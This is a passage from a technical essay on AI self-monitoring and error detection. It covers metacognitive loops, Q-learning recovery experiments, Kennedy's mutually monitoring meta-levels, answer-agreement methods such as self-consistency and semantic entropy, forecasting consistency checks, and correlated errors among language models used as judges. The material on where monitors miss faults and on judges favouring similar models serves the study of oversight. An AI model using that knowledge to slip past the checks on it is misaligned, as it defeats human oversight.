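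The fallback responses matter to the case for the loop because Anderson and Perlis argue that a system can do better after a disturbance if it detects that something is wrong, even when it cannot work out what. The stranded car, for example, could have stopped and called for help without any concept of a fence.

The monitor can get stuck too, because every failed repair is a new anomaly that triggers another repair. Anderson and Perlis therefore keep its reasoning shallow and fast. They also treat a long period without progress as an anomaly, and the monitor must then abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. Like any time limit, this will stop some sound but slow repairs.

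### How active logic records a contradiction

The loop grew out of active logic, in which reasoning takes time. A conclusion counts only after the program has derived it, and each derivation takes one step of a clock, whereas textbook logic treats everything that follows from a set of beliefs as already settled. Beliefs carry over from one step to the next unless they directly contradict each other or go out of date, as the belief about the current time does.

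If the program held both P and not-P at step i, the contradiction rule adds the statement Contra(i, P, not-P) at step i + 1, which records that the two beliefs conflicted at step i. The new statement is about the program's own reasoning, and further rules can use it like any other belief.

Anderson and Perlis illustrate the rule with a missed lunch. Person B is waiting in a restaurant and expects to see person A at noon. B has a rule that turns an expectation into a belief at the expected time. For readability, B makes one inference a minute in the example.

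| Time | What changes in B's beliefs |
|---|---|
| 11:59 | B does not see A, and expects to see A at 12:00 |
| 12:00 | The clock reaches the time of the expectation |
| 12:01 | The rule fires and instructs B to add "I see A" |
| 12:02 | "I see A" is now a belief, alongside the observation "I do not see A" |
| 12:03 | B records that these two beliefs conflicted at 12:02, and neither carries over |

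This converts an expectation check into a consistency check. Anderson and Perlis found that they could express a very wide range of anomalies in the same form, so one simple rule can detect them all. The record doesn't show which of the two beliefs is wrong. A may be late, or B may have overlooked A at the next table. The assessment step chooses between these explanations. In the example, it classifies the anomaly as a missed appointment and suggests phoning A.

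When the program believes both P and not-P, it drops both so that the contradiction can't be used to prove every statement. However, it keeps any conclusions it drew from P before not-P arrived until something contradicts them.

The rule detects only direct contradictions, so it does not fire on the circular plan, which puts the pharmacy before the school, the school before the bakery and the bakery before the pharmacy. At the next step, the program may combine the first two statements and conclude that the pharmacy comes before the bakery. One step later, it may infer that the bakery does not come before the pharmacy. This directly contradicts the third statement, and the program records the conflict one step after that. If the program draws other inferences instead, the contradiction can go undetected indefinitely.

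Anderson and Perlis accept this. Consistency is undecidable in an expressive language, so any reasoner that uses one has to settle for a "hit-or-miss approach" to finding contradictions. They add that a hidden contradiction which causes trouble may sooner or later show up as a direct one. The undecidability is hard to dispute, but they can only hope that the contradiction will surface in time. The van may have left before the program draws the inference that exposes the problem with the plan. The approach is therefore better suited to a robot that can stop and reconsider than to one whose first mistake is irreversible.

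### From signs of trouble to causes and repairs

In the first versions of the loop, programmers wrote separate assessment rules for each host. In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues describe a version meant to work with any host. They assume that a system can fail in only finitely many ways if the failures are described abstractly enough. Their monitor uses three linked ontologies, or hierarchies of concepts, covering indications (signs of trouble), failures (possible causes) and responses.

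For example, a program learning to find rewards on a grid steps left into a square where it expects a reward. It also expects its horizontal coordinate to fall by one and its vertical coordinate to stay the same. The coordinates change as expected, but no reward arrives. The monitor registers the indication "reward not received", which is linked to two possible causes, "sensor failure" and "model error". One kind of model error is a predictive model that no longer fits the world, and this leads to the general response "modify predictive models". This program, the monitor's host, can do that by erasing what it has learned about rewards. The host's designer supplies the concrete actions, and either the designer or the monitor supplies the expectations. The concepts and links that connect expectations to actions are the same for every host.

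Earlier versions linked signs directly to responses. Schmill and colleagues added a layer of causes between them because one sign can have several causes and one cause can produce several signs.

The monitor's first explanation for a contradiction can be wrong. In one case, a user orders "the Boston train" to New York, sees ALFRED send the wrong one, and objects. The order and the objection contradict each other, and ALFRED first deletes the older instruction, which removes the contradiction but not its cause. When the user repeats the order, the contradiction returns. The monitor then lowers its rating of the first explanation and turns to the next, that ALFRED carried out the order wrongly, so ALFRED picks a different train.

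Schmill and colleagues ranked the candidates by spreading activation, in which an active concept passes some of its activation along its links. Cox and Perlis (2011), in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, instead treat the three ontologies as a Bayesian network, a graph whose links represent how one variable affects the probability of another. Every variable is true or false. An indication is true if the monitor has detected it. A failure is true if it has happened. The monitor can't observe this, so it computes the probability of a failure from the indications. A response is true if it is likely to repair the failure. Each response has a cost, and the monitor picks the one with the highest expected utility.

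The best repair is the one with the highest expected utility, which may not address the most likely cause. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that the reward model is out of date and a 30% chance that a sensor has failed. A successful repair adds 50 points. Relearning the model would fix an outdated model, but attempting it subtracts 30 points. Recalibrating would fix the sensor, and attempting it subtracts 2. Relearning has an expected utility of 0.7 × 50 − 30 = 5 and recalibrating has 0.3 × 50 − 2 = 13, so the monitor should try recalibrating the sensor first.

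Such a network can only distribute probability over the causes it contains. If it has no variable for a failure, the symptoms will raise the probability of some other failure that often produces them. Broad categories reduce this risk but give less guidance on how to respond. Schmill and colleagues tested the loop in Bolo, a tank game in which their program captured gun emplacements by driving over them. They then armed some of the emplacements, and these destroyed the tank. The monitor flagged the loss and led the program to a new plan in which it first disabled the emplacement by shooting at it. The ontology classes both the armed emplacement and the wrong train as model errors. The program could repair the plan because it already had methods for revising plans and a description of what firing does.

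*Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012) lists five types of system to which the group attached the loop: a reinforcement learner, a dialogue agent, a tank game, a robot navigation system and a commonsense reasoner. It reports that performance improved in each case but gives no figures. The group published detailed measurements only for the reinforcement learner.

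### A learner whose rewards change

Reinforcement learning programs find out by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, placed one on an 8×8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward action a will lead to from square s. After each action it updates the estimate:

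Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new square, and max Q(s′, b) is the highest estimate for any action available there. The learning rate α was 0.5, and the factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.9. The program took the action with the highest estimate 95% of the time and a random action otherwise.

After 10,000 actions, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards, for instance from 10 and −10 to −10 and 10, and let the program continue for another 10,000. They tried 22 such changes and ran each 20 times. The score was the program's average reward per action divided by the average an ideal policy would earn. When the rewards are 10 and −10, for example, the ideal policy always heads for the 10, which is seven steps away on average, so it earns about 1.43 per action.

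Anderson and colleagues rated the severity of each change on a scale from 0 to 8. They counted the squares in which the best direction had changed, divided by 16, added 3 if a bad reward had become good, and added 1 if a good one had become bad. A bad reward that becomes good is hard to discover because the program has learned to avoid it. Even from a neighbouring square, it steps into that corner only one time in 80, when it acts at random (5% of the time) and picks the right one of four directions. The ordinary learner's scores fell as severity rose, with a correlation of −0.85.

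The simplest version of the monitor erased all the estimates and started again whenever the expected reward failed to arrive three times in a row. This helped after severe changes but did harm after mild ones. When the rewards went from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19, the monitor discarded a policy that was still good. It could also be slow to react to a severe change. If a corner's reward goes from 10 to −10, one visit cuts the estimate for that step from 10 to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0, ignoring later rewards. Other routes now look better, and only two squares lead into the corner, so it may take a long time for a third surprise to occur.

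A "sensitive" version counted a violation when a reward had an unexpected value, when the gap between rewards was three times as long as expected, or when the average reward per action dropped to 85% of the expected level. After three violations it started again. It reacted faster to severe changes, but it also reacted to minor fluctuations, and in some runs it went through three or four policies although the world had changed only once. Its average score was 0.546, compared with 0.545 for the simple version, because the false alarms cancelled out almost all of the gain from better detection.

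The researchers also tried a gentler response, which kept the estimates and temporarily raised the share of random actions to 80% to make the program explore. The "sophisticated" version chose between the two responses by scoring each violation. A long gap or a low average scored 2 points, and an unexpected reward scored from 1 for a mild surprise to 4 for a serious change of sign. If three violations added up to more than 7 points, the program started again. Otherwise it raised the share of random actions by 10 percentage points for every point scored, then lowered it gradually over 2,000 actions. It waited 2,000 actions after each response before responding again.

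| Version | Response to three violations | Average score after the change | Score in the last 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | Start again | 0.545 | Not reported |
| Sensitive | Start again | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 80% random actions for 2,000 actions | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | 80% random actions, falling to 5% over 2,000 actions | 0.526 | 0.66 |
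| Sophisticated | Start again or explore, depending on severity | 0.567 | Not reported |

The sophisticated version scored 7% higher than the ordinary learner, a modest gain from a few lines of extra code. Most of the gain came from choosing a better response, since the sensitive version detected changes in much the same way. The ranking also depends on how long the environment stays unchanged. Steady exploration had the worst average over the whole period but the best reported score at the end, because the program first gave up rewards to gather information and then used what it had learned. If the test had run for 50,000 actions instead of 10,000, steady exploration might well have overtaken the others.

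The two accounts of the experiment differ on where the sophisticated version is weak. Anderson and Perlis report some under-performance after mid-range changes. Anderson and colleagues report that it never did worse than the ordinary learner but could fall behind the sensitive version after severe changes, especially when a reward changed sign. They attribute this to missing information. The program avoids the corner that has changed most, so it underestimates the change and explores a little when it should start again. Both descriptions may refer partly to the same runs, because if the only change of sign is a bad reward becoming good, the change scores from 3 to 7, which includes the middle of the scale.

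Anderson and colleagues also give a rule for when a monitor of this kind helps. The monitor improves performance when D × V is greater than F × I, where D is the number of real changes it detects, V is the average gain from responding to one, F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average loss from each. If a needed restart gains 1,000 points of reward and a needless one loses 200, the monitor helps as long as it raises fewer than five false alarms for each real detection. The rule leaves out the overhead of running the monitor, which they treated separately and found to be close to zero in this experiment.

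Starting again is a good response only if the world has changed. If the reward signal is faulty, relearning will teach the program the fault. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) proposes a learner that monitors its own stability, restricts its learning when trust in the process falls, and restores that trust later. The 2006 monitor does the opposite and responds to trouble by learning more. A drop in performance is not enough to tell which response is right.

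Anderson and colleagues prefer monitoring performance to monitoring the world because the world is vast, while the system is small and its performance variables are known. They argue that changes that don't affect performance are not worth the effort of noting. They concede one exception, in which a reward improves in a region that the program has learned to avoid. Performance stays as expected, so the program detects nothing and misses the opportunity. The same reasoning applies to dangers that have not yet done any damage, such as a closed bridge on a delivery van's route, which doesn't affect the van's schedule until the van reaches it.

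### Traces in Meta-AQUA and impasses in Soar

A monitor that checks only a system's results has little evidence about what caused a failure. Meta-AQUA, which Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram developed in the 1990s, can also use a trace of its own reasoning. In one of its stories, a police dog barks at a suitcase in an airport. The program's knowledge of dogs links barking to threats, so its initial explanation is that the suitcase threatened the dog. The story then reveals that the dog had smelled drugs.

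Meta-AQUA detects a problem in an ordinary way, when an expectation is violated. Unlike other systems, it then compares a trace of its reasoning, which lists the question it asked, the knowledge it retrieved and the explanation it built, with stored patterns of typical reasoning failures. This lets it distinguish between lacking the right explanation and failing to retrieve one it has in memory. Both would look like the same wrong answer from outside, but the first requires new knowledge and the second a better index to old knowledge. Caro et al. (2019) likewise propose a metacognitive cycle for detecting both reasoning and memory anomalies. Such diagnoses are more precise than "model error", but designers have to supply both the trace and the catalogue of failures. Meta-AQUA also depends on the story to provide the right explanation eventually.

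Soar, a cognitive architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the 1980s, can detect that it is unable to proceed without using expectations or a trace. At each decision, its rules propose possible next steps, called operators, along with preferences among them. Soar selects an operator if the preferences determine a single choice. Otherwise it reaches an impasse, because there are no candidates, several equally good ones, or conflicting preferences. An impasse also occurs when Soar has selected an operator but has no rule for carrying it out. Soar responds to an impasse by creating a subgoal to resolve it, and can store the result as a new rule so that the same impasse doesn't recur.

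A delivery planner might reach an impasse when the pharmacy and the school look equally good as the next stop. Soar could resolve it by simulating both routes. Soar always detects an impasse, because an impasse is the state in which its decision procedure has failed to produce a choice. But if the planner has the pharmacy's old address and one route is clearly best, there is no impasse, so impasse detection misses the error. An impasse also doesn't indicate that anything has gone wrong, since Soar does much of its normal planning by resolving impasses.

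### Who monitors the monitor

Any of these monitors can also fail. A second monitor could watch the first, but it would need a third to watch it, and so on. In *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman avoid this regress by arranging the monitors in a closed loop.

*Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) summarises the experiments, which took place in a simulated world called Treasure. A vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and the vehicle "dies" if the total falls below a minimum. The program that controls the vehicle consists of condition-action rules, such as a rule to turn when there is a ditch ahead, and it records each rule that fires in a trace. A meta level learns which patterns of firing go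 with which normal activities, and later compares new traces with these patterns.

Training two meta levels to monitor each other takes three phases. In the first, both observe the object level in a protected environment and learn its normal patterns. In the second, the researchers allow attacks on the object level only. The meta levels take turns, with one detecting and repairing the damage while the other records the resulting traces. In the third, attacks can target any level, and each meta level uses what it has learned to detect faults in the other.

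Without the second phase, neither meta level would have observed the other handling a fault. Handling an alarm involves rules that rarely fire, so one meta level might classify the other's first real alarm as a malfunction. Kennedy acknowledges that the phase assumes a meta level behaves in roughly the same way when it repairs its partner as when it repairs the object level. The design uses the same components for both tasks to make this assumption plausible.

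The researchers then injected faults. Some affected perception, so that the vehicle would not register a nearby ditch, and others affected the components for detection and recovery. The meta level diagnosed a fault only if the trace was unusual and the state of the world was also getting unexpectedly worse. It then replaced the affected component with a trusted backup.

Requiring both signs reduces false alarms, because a vehicle in an unfamiliar but harmless situation will often produce unusual traces, but it also means the monitor misses more real faults. Suppose that in a healthy system 5% of periods have an unusual trace and 4% have an unexpected worsening, and that the two are independent. Only 0.2% of periods will then raise a false alarm. If a real fault produces an unusual trace 90% of the time and a visible worsening 60% of the time, again independently, the monitor will catch 54%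 of faults. These numbers are illustrative, because Kennedy reports that the repairs worked but gives no detection rates.

The design misses some faults. If someone changes a stored address, the same rules fire in the same order and the trace looks normal, even if the journey ends badly. A fault that does damage only much later produces an odd trace but no immediate drop in performance. The repair also fails if the trusted backup contains the same programming error as the component it replaces.

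Reusing components also makes common-cause errors more likely, because two meta levels that run the same code will share any mistake in it. Kennedy observes that if both use the same knowledge and methods, the second provides no grounds for doubting the first. Her remedy, still a proposal in 2008, is to give them different ways of monitoring the object level. One could track which rules fire while the other tracks changes in short-term memory.

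Two monitors can also identify each other as faulty. In one scheme that Kennedy describes, the first monitor to decide on an action blocks the others. This prevents interference but favours a corrupted monitor that acts quickly. For a hostile environment she suggests a majority vote, which needs at least three monitors. She had already trained three in the Treasure world, each monitoring the other two. Voting was then part of their normal behaviour, so the monitors also had to learn to recognise it, and she expected the training to be a significant challenge for large real-world systems. In a vote among three, two monitors that share a fault will outvote the sound one. Kennedy concedes that some gaps in coverage will remain and asks only that the system protect every component essential to its survival.

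### Faults that the designers chose

A deliberate disturbance makes cause and effect fairly clear. On the 8×8 grid, the researchers knew exactly when the rewards changed, and they ran the same changes with and without a monitor. The difference between 0.530 and 0.567 is therefore good evidence that the monitor helped the learner recover from those changes. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would help with other changes, because Anderson and colleagues designed the sophisticated version after seeing how the simpler ones failed, then scored it on the same 22 changes. They report no held-out set of changes, so some of the gain may come from fitting the points and thresholds to the test.

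The changes were also very similar. Each altered the values of the rewards in the same two corners, once, at a known step. None moved a reward, blocked a square, reversed the effect of an action or corrupted the table of estimates. The rewards were free of noise, so any unexpected value was a reliable sign of change. Anderson and colleagues see no reason in principle why the method should fail with noisy rewards, provided the monitor has a model of how much they vary, but they did not test this. They also ran similar experiments with two other learning algorithms, SARSA and prioritized sweeping. Changes harmed these algorithms much as they harmed Q-learning, so Anderson and colleagues infer that a monitor would help them equally.

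The argument that the loop can catch faults beyond those tested rests more on the monitor's design than on the test results. An expectation check only has to monitor something that a failure will affect, and nobody has to foresee the cause. This is a good reason to expect the loop to catch some faults that its designers never imagined. Measuring how many would require disturbances chosen by people who had no part in the design. Perlis and Cox describe a simulated Mars rover environment that would suit such a test, with a common interface for introducing disturbances and scoring the results, but they give no scores from it. Even outsiders can only include faults they think of, and the share of those that a monitor catches is a fair estimate for other faults only if the others disturb the monitored quantities in the same way.

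## Checking by agreement between answers

The monitors of the 2000s compared a program's performance with expectations its designers had supplied. Few such expectations exist for a language model that answers questions on any subject, but an engineer can ask it the same question many times and compare the answers. If the question has one right answer and two of the model's answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it supports an answer only to the extent that wrong answers would have differed from one another.

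### Voting over sampled answers

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can lead to different chains of thought and different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

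One of Wang and colleagues' questions describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B chose the most probable token at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its sampled chains of reasoning reached the right answer, 25. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The researchers hypothesize that correct chains, even when they take different routes, tend to agree on the final answer more than mistaken chains do.

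On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words, LaMDA-137B scored 8.2% both with and without voting. Usually, 5 or 10 samples were enough to produce most of the gain. These models are long obsolete, but the statistics behind the method apply to any model.

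If more than half of a model's samples are right, a large enough vote will almost certainly be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that even 30% can be enough if the wrong answers are diverse. For example, the other 70% might be split evenly among seven wrong answers. But if half of all samples give the same wrong answer, that answer will win, and extra samples will make this more certain. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 41 times. The majority is right about 90% of the time if each sample is independently right with probability 0.6, but only about 10% of the time if that probability is 0.4. The guide lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of voting, but this can't hold for every question. Average accuracy rises when the gains on questions where the right answer is the most common one outweigh the losses on the others.

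Low agreement between samples can also warn that an answer may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. The probabilities that PaLM assigned to its own chains were much less useful. They were all quite close to each other, so weighting each vote by its chain's length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as the unweighted vote.

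### Semantic entropy

A program can easily count votes when the answers are numbers, but sentences are harder because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning before measuring disagreement. They aim to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

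The method samples ten answers at temperature 1. Another language model then judges whether one answer implies a second and the second implies the first, and if both hold, the two answers go into the same group. Finally, the method computes the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each group and ln is the natural logarithm. In the simplest version, p is the group's share of the samples. The standard version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, and performs about equally well.

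Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a pharmacy is. It says Mill Street seven times, Station Road twice and High Street once. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy H is about 0.80. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten identical answers give −1 × ln 1 = 0, even if the pharmacy has moved from the address they name.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and simple mathematics. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true after showing it the alternatives, and 0.687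 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. Unlike semantic entropy, the last two methods need labelled examples.

This test counted every wrong answer as a failure, including consistent errors, which the method can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a main type of error, because the activation classifier could in principle detect other kinds of mistake too and still did worse. But that classifier was simple and was trained on only 400 questions from each set, so it may have scored lower partly because it was weak.

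The grouping step introduces its own errors. When asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these into separate groups and raised a false alarm, although a user would probably accept either answer. Grouping also requires computation beyond generating the answers, because each new answer must be compared, in both directions, with one member of every existing group. Ten identical answers require 18 judgments, and ten different ones require 90.

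To check longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then measured how much GPT-4's answers to those questions varied. This measure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a comparison of single words that takes less compute. It counts how often each word in an answer, or a very similar word, occurs across a set of samples, and flags rare words as suspicious. This can expose a name that the model made up for one answer, but it misses a false name that occurs in every sample, because that name's frequency is high.

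### Checks across related questions

An evaluator can compare an AI system's answers by repeating a question or by asking different questions whose answers must be consistent. For example, a forecaster that gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, although the conflict doesn't show which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where nobody can say what the right answer is.

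Their clearest case is chess, where programs play far better than people but their ratings should still obey simple symmetries. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, one such program, rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. In one position from a master-level game, it recommended a move for Black and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. Once Black had made the move, its estimate fell to 0%.

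These failures were rare partly because Fluri and colleagues chose positions at random. An algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to increase the inconsistency found up to nine times as many serious failures. A low failure rate in random tests can therefore understate how often a system will fail when someone is looking for its weaknesses.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fluri and colleagues counted a violation above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of pairs of an event and its negation, 12.5% of sets of paraphrases and 58.8% of questions testing Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A. They also asked the same question four times in the same words, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations on paraphrases. Most of this inconsistency therefore depended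 on the wording, and a monitor that only repeats the original question would have missed it.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten logical rules and scored violations by how much money a bettor could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and will buy bets at those prices. It pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens and 0.50 for one worth 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends 1.10, receives 1 and loses 0.10 whatever happens.

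Paleka and colleagues use a different market, in which the price of a bet changes as people trade. Their score for the same pair is about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing a check. This score penalises inconsistency more heavily near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its negation also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but score about 0.057. The heavier penalty makes sense because the two answers imply an 11% and a 1% chance that the event won't happen, and that difference in risk can matter a great deal.

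Paleka and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and two early reasoning models. One of the reasoning models, o1-mini, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs built from prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs built from news articles. Whether such failures predict bad forecasts depends on the check. The researchers compared the violation scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and an outcome coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better on both measures.

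| Check | Rule | Correlation with Brier score, prediction-market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal answers | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |

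The conditional check helps identify good forecasters even before the events have happened. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. However, the models' error rates on a general-knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check seems to measure more than general ability. Because these correlations compare whole forecasters, a user can't use them to identify which of one forecaster's answers to distrust.

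A forecaster can also pass many checks when its answers carry no information. One that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A forecaster whose probabilities are coherent but badly wrong is more dangerous. If it assigns 0.95 to an event that doesn't happen and 0.05 to the negation, no bettor can guarantee a profit against it, yet its squared error is about 0.90. The incoherent forecaster that gave the same event 0.6 has a squared error of 0.36.

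For the same reason, making a system more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts so that related answers agreed. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar problem when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. If developers train a model to pass a particular check, passing it becomes weaker evidence that the model's beliefs are sound.

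### When two checks miss the same failures

Engineers often combine checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a delivery company runs two checks on every plan, and each misses a share q of the bad plans. If the misses are independent, both checks miss a share q². If the misses have correlation ρ, the share becomes

q² + ρq(1 − q).

The extra term is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables, which equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Each standard deviation here is the square root of q(1 − q). With q = 10%, the results are:

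| Correlation ρ | Bad plans that both checks miss | Share of one check's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of bad plans that get through. At 0.5, the second check catches less than half of the bad plans the first one missed.

Adding more checks may barely help. Suppose 5% of bad plans contain an error that no check of this kind can detect, such as an old address in the customer record, and each check independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each check then misses 10% of bad plans, and the misses of any two checks have a correlation of about 0.47. Two checks together miss about 5.3% of bad plans, and ten still miss 5%. Each added check can also raise more false alarms. Two independent checks that each flag 10% of sound plans will together flag 19%.

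### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

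Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

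Of the 27 programs, six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and all succeeded on more than 99%. Even so, eight of them failed at once on some inputs. If all 27 had each failed independently on 1% of inputs, the chance of eight or more failing together even once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000. Most of the programs were far more reliable than that, so the true chance under independence would be much smaller. Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

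The programs shared no code, so the common failures must have had another source. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. One reservation is that the programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience, and that they all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson limited their statistical conclusion to that problem. The result shows that engineers can't calculate the reliability of the group by multiplying the failure rates of its members. Multiple versions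 can still be useful, since a majority vote corrects every failure that only a few programs share. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for extremely reliable software, because nobody can run enough tests to check a predicted joint failure rate of, for example, one in a trillion runs.

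The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing a program several times. Language models have made this much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with multiple versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they share an author, whereas Knight and Leveson's versions were at least written by different students.

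### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies can help, but how much depends on how different their mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, it compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

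Two effects could raise the 60% above the rate expected from random choice, even if the models have no flaw in common. Question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so even unrelated people would often pick the same one. And if an answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on the option that is actually correct, and the analysis will count this as a shared error. Tempting options are still a problem for a monitor, however, because two models that choose the same wrong option will confirm each other's answer.

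More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure called CAPA. They started from an older measure, error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

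(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When both models have the same accuracy, this measure equals ρ in the formula for correlated misses, so these two models would both be wrong on 5.5% of questions. CAPA refines the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probabilities the models assign to each option.

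Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). This pattern held when they controlled for the judged model's accuracy. Similarly, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key and found that this judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

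### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

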